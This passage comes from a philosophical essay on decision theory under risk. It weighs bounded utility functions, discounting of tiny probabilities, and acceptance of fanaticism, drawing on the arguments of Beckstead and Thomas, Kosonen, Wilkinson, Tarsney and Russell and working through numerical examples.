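At the top of the table, this agent still gambles on tiny chances of saving very many people. She will let one person die for a one-in-5-billion chance of saving slightly more than 10 billion people. She also prefers many of Kosonen's charities to saving one life for certain, up to Charity I, which has one chance in a billion of saving 10 billion people. She rejects Charity J, which has one chance in 10 billion of saving 100 billion people, and all the later charities.

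When a certain option is good enough, every agent with bounded utility turns down gambles that most people would find very attractive. One such agent would rather save a trillion people for certain than have a 99 percent chance of saving any larger number, even 10¹⁰⁰.

### A thousand small improvements

One might defend that refusal by saying that even slightly reducing the chance of an enormous benefit is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a series of prospects in which each step removes only a small part of an unlikely benefit.

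In the first prospect, P, a raffle has a 10 percent chance of producing a golden ticket, which activates a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. In P₁ the mechanism saves 10,000 people, but 1 percent of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. In each later prospect, the mechanism saves ten times as many people as in the one before if it works, and one fewer if it malfunctions.

| Prospect | Mechanism works (9.9%) | Mechanism malfunctions (0.1%) | No golden ticket (90%) |
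|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| P₁ | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| P₂ | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| P₁₀₀₀ | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0 |

Each step seems clearly worth taking. If so, P₁₀₀₀ is better than P by transitivity, and a large enough prize makes up for the fall in probability from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. We can make the same argument against any other case of timidity.

The agent with the utility function n/(n + 10¹⁰) accepts the first nineteen steps and refuses the twentieth. The twentieth step would save 10²³ people instead of 10²² in the 9.9 percent case, and 980 instead of 981 in the 0.1 percent case. She refuses because the one life matters more to her than the additional 9 × 10²², even though it is at stake in a case 99 times less likely.

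With these numbers she still prefers P₁₀₀₀ to P, because 1,000 lives are far below her limit. But suppose P saves a trillion people and each step subtracts a billion from the number saved after a malfunction. She then refuses the sixth step and prefers P to the final prospect, however many people it might save.

This objection assumes only that, at odds of 99 to 1, saving ten times as many people is always worth the risk of saving one fewer. It does not assume that every life adds the same amount of utility, and someone whose utility is ln(1 + n) also accepts all 1,000 steps. Anyone who thinks utility is bounded has to deny the objection's assumption, which is much harder to deny than the claim that a tiny chance of a vast prize is better than a certain good.

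### A second of misery

Beckstead and Thomas's next example uses a fair coin, so no one can blame the result on tiny probabilities.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ happy years bring a person close enough to the upper limit on her utility, the other 10⁸⁰ or so years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so she chooses A.

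How many years this takes depends on the function. If x happy years have a utility of x/(x + 100), and short periods of misery count for as much as equal periods of happiness, she still chooses B in this example. She switches to A if the smaller prize is more than about 316 billion years. Any bounded function has such a threshold, because the utility left to gain shrinks towards zero as the smaller prize grows, while the extra second stays equally bad.

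Someone might accept this for a single life, reasoning that nobody has much use for 10⁸⁰ years. Kosonen's version, with different people, is harder to accept. We choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first creates a large number of happy people on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates a far larger number of happy people on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is again n/(n + 10¹⁰) and a headache is as bad as a millionth of a happy life is good. Once the smaller population is above 10²⁶, the agent gives up an even chance of any larger one for an even chance of sparing one person a headache.

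### Betting on a conspiracy theory

A main attraction of a bound is that it seems to stop remote possibilities from deciding what we do. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case, "Lingering doubt", in which it has the opposite effect. The inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that life in the past was as good as theirs. But their historians cannot rule out an unlikely conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. The inhabitants can either try to give everyone alive a modest benefit, which will work only if the records are accurate, or try to give a few people a similar benefit, which will work only if the conspiracy theory is true.

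An agent with bounded utility may choose the second option. If the records are accurate, the world is already near the limit and nothing she does can improve it much. If they are false, the world is far from the limit and a small benefit matters a great deal.

We can put numbers on this by applying n/(n + 10¹⁰) to the value of all of history, measured in happy lives. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the records are false, and that history is worth 10¹⁸ lives if they are accurate and nothing overall if they are false. The first option is as good as a billion extra lives if the records are accurate, and the second is as good as one extra life if they are false. The first adds about 10⁻¹⁷ to expected utility and the second about 10⁻¹⁶, so she chooses a benefit that is a billion times smaller and almost a million times less likely.

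A similar calculation applies to the risk of extinction. Suppose there will be 10¹⁵ happy lives in the future if humanity survives and none if it does not, and that the chance of extinction is one in a million. The agent can either add 1,000 happy lives whatever happens or slightly reduce the risk. With linear utility, she would choose to reduce the risk only if she could lower it by more than one in a trillion. With the bounded function, a reduction of slightly more than one in 10 trillion is enough. The extra lives add almost nothing to her utility unless humanity dies out, which is very unlikely, whereas preventing extinction raises her utility from 0 almost to the limit. In this case, the bound makes her more willing to act on a tiny probability.

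Despite these examples, the bound still prevents her from giving up a guaranteed good future for a minute chance of a better one. But someone who objects in general to letting tiny probabilities outweigh guaranteed benefits will need more than a bound.

### Better for everyone, but worse overall

Kosonen raises a different problem for people who rank outcomes by total well-being. If they apply a bounded utility function to that total, they must sometimes prefer a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. This violates the *ex ante* Pareto principle, under which a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

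For example, a trillion people might face a choice between one unit of well-being each for certain and a single draw with a 99 percent chance of giving them two units each and a 1 percent chance of giving them all nothing. If a person is better off with the option that has higher expected well-being, the draw is better for everyone, since it offers each person an expected 1.98 units instead of 1. But if utility is n/(n + 10¹⁰), where n is total well-being, the certain option has a utility of 0.9901, while the draw has an expected utility of only 0.9851.

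The person choosing can reply that she is worried about everyone losing at once. If each person had a separate draw, she would choose the draws, because the total would almost certainly be very close to 1.98 trillion, which has a utility of about 0.995. Caring about a shared disaster is not obviously a mistake. But she still has to tell a trillion people that, for the sake of the total, she is refusing a risk that each of them has reason to want her to take.

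### What speaks for a bound

Utility can be bounded when value is not, so an agent can prefer A and still agree that 10⁸⁰ happy years are vastly better than 10¹⁰. She can explain her preference by saying that she is very cautious about risks when so much is at stake. The coin toss looks most absurd if we read A's higher utility as a claim that the longer life is hardly better.

Beckstead and Thomas accept that this is consistent, but they find such caution implausibly extreme, since the gamble has even odds and the worst extra result is one second of misery. Buchak's theory also rules out this defence, because its risk function already represents the agent's attitude to risk. Utility there describes how good outcomes are, so a bound on it is most naturally a limit on value. One could offset the bound with a risk function that favours gambling, but the agent would then take far too many risks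 in ordinary life.

Other defenders hold that goodness itself levels off. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues for this by trying to imagine an ideal world. Its author finds that the improvements get smaller and the world seems to approach an optimum, whether the improvements involve more happy people or one very happy person. If value had no limit, we could always make the world substantially better by changing a few more details.

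A commenter suspects this impression may come from people getting used to pleasures. The impression is also weak evidence about numbers of people, because nobody can picture the difference between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ happy lives. Another commenter predicts that someone close to her maximum utility would become jaded and stop caring about anything new. That does not follow, because she still prefers every improvement she can have without risk, and the bound affects only what she will gamble to get it.

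The best argument for a bound is that it avoids contradictions in cases with infinitely many outcomes. With the utility function n/(n + 10¹⁰), a St Petersburg gamble that saves 2ⁿ lives is worth about as much as saving 33 people for certain, so it is better than some of its possible results and worse than others, as a gamble should be. A version that saves one more person in every case is slightly better. Bounded theories also satisfy both of the dominance principles that reckless theories have trouble satisfying.

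How much this matters depends on whether we care more about consistency in unlimited gambles or sensible answers in finite ones. The bounded agent makes strange choices in the raffle, the coin toss and the utopia, but those choices never contradict one another. The reckless agent's choices are also consistent in finite cases.

Some philosophers have recently looked for a middle position. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that common sense requires a more moderate view than fanaticism. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks that sceptics of fanaticism should become permissivists. On this view, rationality neither requires people to chase tiny chances of vast goods nor forbids it. A person may then have a bounded utility function without claiming that everyone else should have one.

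### How high should the limit be?

Anyone who adopts a bound has to decide where to put it. The number B has meaning only in comparison with the utility of something familiar, such as saving one life, since we can double B by doubling every utility. We could ask an agent how small the chance of a prize must be before she would rather save one life for certain, however large the prize. If she says one in 10 billion, her bound is 10 billion times the utility of saving one life.

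The table shows what follows from different answers if her utility has the form n/(n + k).

| k | Chance needed to beat one certain life | Certain lives that beat a 99% chance of any number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 99 million |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 990 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| 10⁵⁰ | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁵¹ |

If k is 1 million, she would rather save 100 million people for certain than take a 99 percent chance of saving all 8 billion people alive. If k is 10⁵⁰, she chooses sensibly there but will give up a life for a chance so small that it might as well be zero. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects more generally that a low bound looks like indifference to how many people are affected, while a very high one is no different in practice from no bound. The reply is that the bound should be well above our hopes for humanity, but not wildly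 above them.

Under that reply, the agent makes no strange refusals in the choices we are likely to face, but she still accepts most of the long shots. It helps a little to change the shape of the curve so that utility rises almost in proportion to lives at first and covers the last few percent very slowly. The agent will then refuse a 99 percent gamble only when the certain option is far larger than before. She must still refuse some such gambles, because utility eventually comes within 1 percent of its limit.

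Whether the choice of height is arbitrary depends on what the utility function is for. If it describes one person's preferences, her limit is no more arbitrary than her willingness to pay for insurance, and we can discover it by offering her gambles. The complaint is more serious if the function is meant to rank policies by how good they are for the world. Two officials with the same evidence and the same concern for every life could disagree about a policy only because one has a limit of 10¹⁰ lives and the other a limit of 10²⁰, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for preferring either number.

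Being unsure how high the limit should be creates a further problem. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that the limit is 10¹⁰ times the value of one life and 1 percent confident that it is 10²⁰ times. If she gives the first life saved the same value on both views and averages their utilities, her limit becomes about 10¹⁸, so the chance needed to beat one certain life falls from one in 10 billion to about one in a billion billion. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the limit can disappear altogether, because a person who handles uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility must be reckless if she gives any credence at all to a reckless theory.

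## The costs of ignoring very small probabilities

Someone who finds a ceiling on utility hard to believe can leave utility unbounded and change how probabilities count. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the first version of the St Petersburg game, suggested this in a 1714 letter, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". Beckstead and Thomas take this translation from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who named the idea Nicolausian discounting. A discounter can agree that a prize has one chance in a trillion and still choose as if it had none. She need not doubt the odds, as people do when they find a mugger's promise too large to believe.

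Monton argued in 2019 that we ought to ignore very small probabilities, largely because he wanted to avoid recklessness. Nicholas J. J. Smith had defended the milder view in 2014 that rationality permits people to ignore them but does not require it.

Kosonen reports that Smith wanted a sensible value for the Pasadena game. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The expected utility is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, a series whose sum depends on the order of its terms. If we ignore the least likely results, only finitely many terms remain, and their sum is the same in any order. But Smith allows the threshold for ignoring a result to be lower than every probability in a lottery with finitely many outcomes. His version of the rule therefore need not stop the government from taking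 its gamble with 8 billion lives.

### Where to draw the line

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. He thought reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person may set a different one. Kosonen finds letting people choose their own thresholds reasonable for their own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects are better.

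The choice of threshold can determine whether the government takes its gamble, which has a 99.999 percent chance of killing 8 billion people and a 0.001 percent chance of adding happy lives. With Buffon's threshold, the government ignores the chance of winning and refuses. With Condorcet's or Monton's, it gambles if the prize is large enough. Now suppose it sets the threshold at 0.001 percent, exactly the chance of winning.

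| Chance of winning | Lives the prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.00001, if the government ignores only smaller chances | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.00001, if it also ignores chances equal to the threshold | No prize is large enough |
| 0.000009 | No prize is large enough |

Beckstead and Thomas object that a bet with a 0.000011 chance of winning is almost as objectionable as one with a 0.00001 chance. They see no threshold for ignoring small probabilities that would exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

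A discounter will also pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of a prize, if the increase raises that probability above the threshold. Monton considers giving less weight to probabilities just above the threshold to make the change less abrupt. Kosonen replies that a larger prize can make up for the reduced weight, so the discounter might still pay a significant sum.

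### Problems with the simplest rule

The simplest way to discount is to remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, and calculate expected utility as usual. Kosonen calls this Naive Discounting.

Ignoring very small probabilities can leave an agent with no outcomes to evaluate. Suppose one ticket will be drawn from a raffle of a million, and each ticket would save a different number of people. Every outcome has a probability of one in a million, so an agent who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 ignores them all. She could lower her threshold until some outcomes remain, but that doesn't help in a case from Beckstead and Thomas, where the prize is x years of happy life and x is a random real number between 0 and 1. Each exact length has probability zero, so any positive threshold excludes all of them.

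In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) mentions two repairs. The agent could ignore outcomes many times less likely than the most likely one, or ignore the least likely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. He thinks both are still too sensitive to small differences that split one likely outcome into many unlikely ones.

The description problem is that a discounter's choices can depend on how finely she divides outcomes. Suppose the devil offers her an even chance of ten years of happy life. If she counts "ten years of happy life" as one outcome, she accepts. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If she treats each way as a separate outcome, she ignores them all and sees no benefit in the offer. Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other.

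That helps when the differences do not matter to her, but often they do. Suppose a rescue has a 1 percent chance of saving ten people and a 99 percent chance of saving some number between 1,000,001 and 2,000,000, with each number equally likely. Each of the large numbers has a probability just under one in a million. An agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 removes them all, treats the rescue as certain to save ten people, and would rather save eleven for certain.

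The simplest rule can also violate dominance. If the chance of winning is below the threshold, an agent is indifferent between a free ticket for $1 million and nothing, although the ticket cannot leave her worse off. Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes to break ties is not enough to fix this. The following example assumes that utility is proportional to money and that the threshold is 3 percent, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple.

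| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is better in the second column. But the agent ignores the $100 prize, which has a probability of 1 percent in A and 2 percent in B. A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × 10, or about $5.05, while B is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10, or $5. She therefore prefers A, and because the values differ, a tie-breaking rule would not change her preference.

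She could instead ignore unlikely states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw. Kosonen finds that this can make her preferences circular. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

- She prefers A to B, because a 2 percent chance is just large enough to count and A has an expected payoff of $20.
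- She prefers B to C, because she ignores the 1 percent chance on which C pays more.
- She prefers C to A. Both pay $1,000 on number 1, but only A does on number 2, so she treats the two numbers as separate states with a 1 percent chance each. She ignores both and compares $1 with nothing.

If she compares all three at once, she chooses B. But if someone then withdraws C, which she did not want, she switches to A.

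### Tail discounting

Tail discounting avoids these faults by ignoring the extremes of a lottery instead of its unlikely outcomes. The version that Kosonen sets out has four steps:

1. Arrange the lottery's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Cut away the worst outcomes until the probability removed equals the threshold, and do the same with the best. If an outcome lies across a cut, remove only part of its probability.
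3. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculate the expected utility.
4. Prefer the lottery with the higher result. If there is a tie, compare the ordinary expected utilities.

Tail discounting works even if every exact outcome has probability zero. Describing outcomes in finer detail also causes no problem, because slightly different versions of the same outcome stay next to one another in the order. An agent who uses tail discounting values the rescue at about 1.5 million lives. In Kosonen's example, lotteries A and B are both worth 0.48/0.94 × 10, or about $5.11, after the cuts, and the tie-break favors B. Beckstead and Thomas add that tail discounting is an extreme form of Buchak's risk-weighted theory, so some of the arguments for her theory also support it.

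With a threshold of 0.00001, the government now ignores its entire 0.001 percent chance and refuses the gamble. If the chance rises to 0.0011 percent, a chance of about one in a million remains, and the government gambles if the prize exceeds about 8 × 10¹⁵ lives.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call threshold timidity. If one good outcome has a probability below the threshold and another has a probability above it, the chance of the first is never better than the chance of the second, however much better the first outcome is and however close the probabilities are. In their example, one option is a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold. The other is a chance of creating a single life, with a probability one trillionth of a percent above it. Discounting removes the whole chance of 10⁸⁰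 lives but leaves a small part of the chance of one life, so the discounter prefers the second option.

She might call the threshold vague, but as with the devil's trades, the strange ranking would still occur, and only its location would be unclear. An agent with bounded utility never ranks lotteries this way. She may value 10⁸⁰ lives only slightly more than 10¹⁰, but she does not value them less than one life.

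Tail discounting also makes the value of a long shot depend on what might happen anyway. Someone who thinks she has a 1 percent chance of going to heaven can't ignore a mugger's promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, because she already considers outcomes at least that good too likely to ignore. She could instead apply tail discounting to gains and losses relative to doing nothing. But a rule that sets aside background risks in this way must sometimes prefer one lottery to another even though it offers no better chance of reaching any level of utility and a worse chance of reaching some.

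Tarsney raises a more practical objection. Suppose an agent can save one person for certain or take a 2-in-a-million chance of saving a million people. If her threshold is 0.00001, she saves the one. Now suppose the million already have a 49.9999 percent chance of surviving, and she can either save one other person or raise that chance to 50.0001 percent. The increase is again 2 in a million, but neither outcome is in a tail, so she raises the million's chance, as an expected utility maximiser would.

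Tarsney argues that nearly all real decisions resemble the second case. A voter's candidate usually already has a reasonable chance of winning, and money spent on preventing human extinction slightly changes a risk that is neither 0 nor 100 percent. A donor who adopts tail discounting to stop tiny effects on such risks from outweighing certain benefits may find that it makes no difference.

### A money pump for discounters

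Kosonen also shows that someone can exploit a tail discounter with a short sequence of offers. Suppose her threshold is 1 percent and her utility is proportional to money. She holds a ticket with a 98 percent chance of paying $1. In the other 2 percent of cases, a fair coin decides whether she gains $1 or loses $1 million. The overall chance of the loss is 1 percent, so she ignores it and values the ticket at $1.

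1. An exploiter announces that if the 2 percent case comes up, he will let her cancel the coin toss and leave with nothing.
2. She knows that she would accept, because by then her chance of losing $1 million would be 50 percent.
3. Keeping the ticket with this offer open therefore gives her a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of nothing. After the cuts, this is worth 0.97/0.98, or about 98.98 cents.
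4. For one cent, the exploiter will withdraw the offer. The original ticket minus a cent is worth 99 cents to her, so she pays.

She could have had the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. She has also paid to lose her only protection against the coin toss.

She violates the independence axiom. She prefers nothing to the coin toss, but if we mix each with a 98 percent chance of $1, she prefers the mixture that contains the toss. Mixing makes the loss so unlikely that she ignores it, whatever its size, so she would pay the cent even if she stood to lose $1 trillion.

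Kosonen considers several ways she could avoid the trap. If she judges each offer without thinking about later ones, she keeps her cent, but the exploiter can then reverse the sequence. He starts her with a 98 percent chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. He charges her a cent to replace the nothing with the coin toss, and if the 2 percent case comes up, he charges her again to change it back.

She might instead resolve at the start to refuse both offers and stick to her plan. Then, in the 2 percent case, she must accept an even chance of losing $1 million when she could instead neither gain nor lose anything. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this. People with Allais's preferences can more easily defend sticking to a plan, since it may require nothing worse than choosing a likely $27,000 over a certain $24,000.

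Another policy is to avoid any choice that may lead to a plan she would reject if she could pick from all the plans at once. It gives no guidance here, because both paying and refusing may lead to such a plan. A narrower policy only forbids paying more for a plan she could have for less. This stops her from paying the cent, but an exploiter can get around it by slightly changing the odds on the ticket he sells back, so that the plans are no longer the same.

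A discounter can reply that expected utility maximisers with unbounded utility can be exploited too, as Kosonen acknowledges. But exploiting them requires lotteries with infinitely many outcomes or an endless series of bets, whereas a discounter can be exploited with one ticket and two offers. Even if she never meets an exploiter, her preferences are hard to defend, because she would bind herself in advance to toss the coin if she could.

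### Small risks that add up

In Kosonen's case of "celebratory gunfire", someone fires into the air above a crowd, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 500,000 people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by the falling bullet. If we ignore probabilities below 0.00001, the shot is better for each person. But the shot has a 50 percent chance of hitting somebody, which is too high to ignore and makes it worse overall. Kosonen concludes that discounters must give up the *ex ante* Pareto principle. Bounded utility can conflict with the same principle, so this problem is not a reason to prefer it to discounting.

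Risks to one person can accumulate in the same way. Suppose one of a million tickets will determine how long a woman lives, and every ticket gives her the same very long life. She can make a million trades. Each trade adds a day to every ticket but takes 1,000,001 days from one of them, a different one each time. After all the trades, every ticket has gained a million days and lost 1,000,001, so she is certain to live one day less than if she had made no trades.

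A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.00001 accepts ten of these trades and refuses the eleventh, which would bring the total chance of a much shorter life above the threshold. Tarsney also describes a stricter rule, quantile discounting, that ignores small shifts in probability wherever they occur. An agent who follows it lines up the results of two lotteries from worst to best and prefers the lottery that is better at all but a tiny share of the points. She accepts all million trades, but she also prefers the lottery she started with to the one she ends up with, so her preferences are circular. Tarsney proves that any rule that always ranks a sure improvement above small enough shifts in probability leads to circular preferences, assuming only that every outcome could be better and that a better outcome for certain is preferred to a worse one.

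Tail discounting loses its advantage if each risk is over before the next one arises. Suppose a company has 1,000 factories, and skipping one day's safety check at one factory creates a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal explosion there. If the company considers each check separately, it can skip them all. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one explosion is then about 99.998 percent, and the expected number of explosions is about 11.

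Smith and Monton reply to such problems that we should judge similar choices together. If the company treats skipping checks as a single policy, it cannot ignore the risk. Sensible people think about seat belts this way, but a discounter will find it hard to justify. On the last day of the 30 years, only that day's risk remains, and it is far below her threshold. To count it, she must let past choices affect what she does now. She also has to decide which choices are similar enough to judge together, which is the description problem again, applied to choices instead of outcomes.

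Grouping choices can also lead a discounter to accept gambles she wanted to refuse. Suppose a government that ignores very small probabilities rules 100,000 planets with 8 billion people on each. For every planet, it can take a separate gamble with a 99.999 percent chance of losing the planet and a 0.001 percent chance of winning slightly more than 8 × 10¹⁴ lives. If it considers one planet at a time, it ignores the chance of winning and refuses. If it considers them all together, the chance that at least one gamble pays off is 63 percent, which is too large to ignore. With linear utility, it will then gamble with every planet and almost certainly lose nearly all of them.

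## The case for accepting the conclusion

Putting a ceiling on utility and ignoring small probabilities both lead to choices that are hard to defend. Some philosophers therefore conclude that the original gamble was not absurd, and that a good enough prize makes up for any chance of losing. Wilkinson counts Pascal, Parfit and Hájek among the few who have accepted such verdicts, but thinks they mostly did so because expected value theory requires it. He looks for arguments that should also persuade people who reject that theory.

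### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson's main example is a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. The first would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such computers might run minds indefinitely if the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not. There is a tiny chance that donating to the second charity, and only that, would lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

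Expected value theory would favour the research over saving one life for certain even if the chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The payoff could be finite, as long as it was more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But a donor who chooses the research will almost certainly let someone die and achieve nothing.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he argues that we should give it up because every way of respecting it has worse implications. The arguments he finds strongest concern events that the donor cannot affect.

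### Lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument of this kind, using three prospects, A, B and C. The numbers below adapt their argument to an agent who assigns n lives a utility of n/(n + 10¹⁰).

| Prospect | 50% chance | 1 in 2 trillion chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ lives | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10²⁴ lives | 10²⁴ lives | 0 |
| C | 10²⁴ + 10³⁶ lives | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers B to C because the extra chance of 10²⁴ lives in B adds about 5 × 10⁻¹³ to her expected utility, while the extra 10³⁶ lives in C add only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The extra lives in C add so little because her utility is already very close to its limit with 10²⁴ lives.

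Now suppose that the 10²⁴ lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy, where the agent can't affect them. A is then what happens if she does nothing. B gives her one chance in 2 trillion of creating 10²⁴ lives in our own galaxy, and C gives her an even chance of creating 10³⁶. C offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, yet she prefers B. If she knew that the other galaxy was empty, she would choose C.

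Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory leads to reversals like this one. A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.00001 makes the same choice if we replace the 50 percent chance with exactly 0.00001 and make the other chance a trillion times smaller. She ignores the whole chance of C's larger prize, but a tiny part of the chance in B remains above the threshold. So anyone who insists that C is better, regardless of what is happening in other galaxies, must reject timidity, and if she also accepts transitivity, she is reckless.

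The agent could avoid the reversal by counting only the lives that her choice affects, but then, like a tail discounter who does the same, she will sometimes choose a lottery with plainly worse chances.

### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers have long criticised the view that a world is better the higher its average welfare, because it implies that whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson raises a similar objection to people who reject recklessness. He starts from a principle he calls Background Independence, under which adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change which lottery is better.

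Most bounded utility functions violate this principle. Suppose an official's utility is V/(V + 1,000,000), where V is the total value of history, measured in happy lives. She can either save 100,000 people for certain or take a 5 percent chance of saving 100 million. For simplicity, assume that everything outside ancient Egypt and her decision has a total value of zero.

| Value of life in ancient Egypt | Utility added by saving 100,000 | Utility added by the gamble | Her choice |
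|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0495 | Save 100,000 |
| 10 million happy lives | 0.0008 | 0.0041 | Gamble |

The official therefore needs to know how well life went on the Nile before she can decide whom to save today.

A tail discounter can accept Background Independence, because adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change the order of the outcomes or the gaps between them. But Wilkinson shows that the discounter's choices still depend on how uncertain she is about the past. This version of the argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, and Buchak's theory satisfies it.

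Suppose a discounter ignores chances below 0.00001. She would rather save one person for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million. She is also uncertain about the value of what happened in ancient Egypt, which is unconnected with the result of her gamble. That value could be any whole number of happy lives, positive or negative. Zero is the most likely value, and each step away from zero lowers the probability by one part in 2 million.

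For any target for the total value of the world, saving one person makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the total would otherwise fall exactly one life short. If the long shot succeeds, it makes the difference whenever the total would otherwise fall short by anything from one life to 2 million lives. A shortfall in that range is at least 1.26 million times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one life. So even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the long shot is at least 1.26 times as likely as saving one person to make the difference. Because it gives a better chance of reaching each target, the long shot is the better option by stochastic dominance.

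So the discounter saves the one person if she knows what happened in ancient Egypt, but takes the long shot if she is unsure in this way. The long shot dominates only if her uncertainty puts no limit on how bad the past might have been. If the past had a worst possible value, saving the one person would guarantee a slightly better worst case.

### The Indology objection

Wilkinson then supposes the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well than ancient Egypt. The discounter could study it for years until she knew exactly how much value its history contained. Whatever she found, she would face her original choice with a constant added to every outcome, so by Background Independence she would still save the one person.

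She knows this before she begins. But until she does the research, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness. The argument has three main premises:

1. Stochastic dominance is true.
2. Background Independence is true.
3. If X would be no better than Y whatever the answer to some question, then X is no better than Y now.

Russell calls the third premise Negative Reflection. He shows that these premises lead to recklessness if changes in distant places can always make up for changes nearby.

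### The objections of Russell and Goodsell

Russell accepts that both arguments look strong, but he shows that the general principles behind them also cause problems for reckless agents. The natural principle behind the distant galaxy case is Separability: if X is better than Y, X is still better when we add the same distant lottery to both. The philosopher Zachary Goodsell applied a 2009 result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to population ethics, and Russell adapts their proofs to show that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

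Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, and also tosses a separate bonus coin. The table shows how many happy lives each lottery creates.

| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| X here and Y in a distant galaxy | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |

Suppose W has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. They are correlated so that whenever W creates 2ⁿ lives, one of them creates 1 and the other creates 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. W is better than either X or Y by stochastic dominance, so Separability implies that having W both here and in the distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But both options create 2 × 2ⁿ lives in total, however the coins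 land.

If only the number of lives matters, then Separability is false, and a lottery in a distant galaxy must sometimes change how we should rank two lotteries here. This is true for both reckless and timid agents. Russell concludes that we should be much less confident that the distant lottery is irrelevant to our ranking.

One response applies Separability only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. This restricted version is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to recklessness. Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the reason for ignoring distant events doesn't depend on how many outcomes a lottery has.

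Another response is to keep Separability and deny that only the number of lives matters. For example, a galaxy with n people could have a utility of n/(n + 10¹⁰), and we could add up the utilities of all galaxies. Distant lives would then never affect a choice here, and no prize would justify a gamble at every probability, however small. But it would matter where people live. Two galaxies with 10 billion people each would have a total utility of 1, while a single galaxy with all 20 billion would have only 2/3.

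Russell answers the Indology objection by showing that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together rule out recklessness. A reckless agent is in the same position as Lin, who preferred her unplayed St Petersburg ticket to anything the other ticket could win. If the other ticket has slightly better prizes, it is better than hers by stochastic dominance. But whatever she learns it has paid, it will be no better than hers, so Negative Reflection implies that it was no better to begin with. Negative Reflection, which Wilkinson uses against his opponents, therefore refutes his own view when combined with stochastic dominance.

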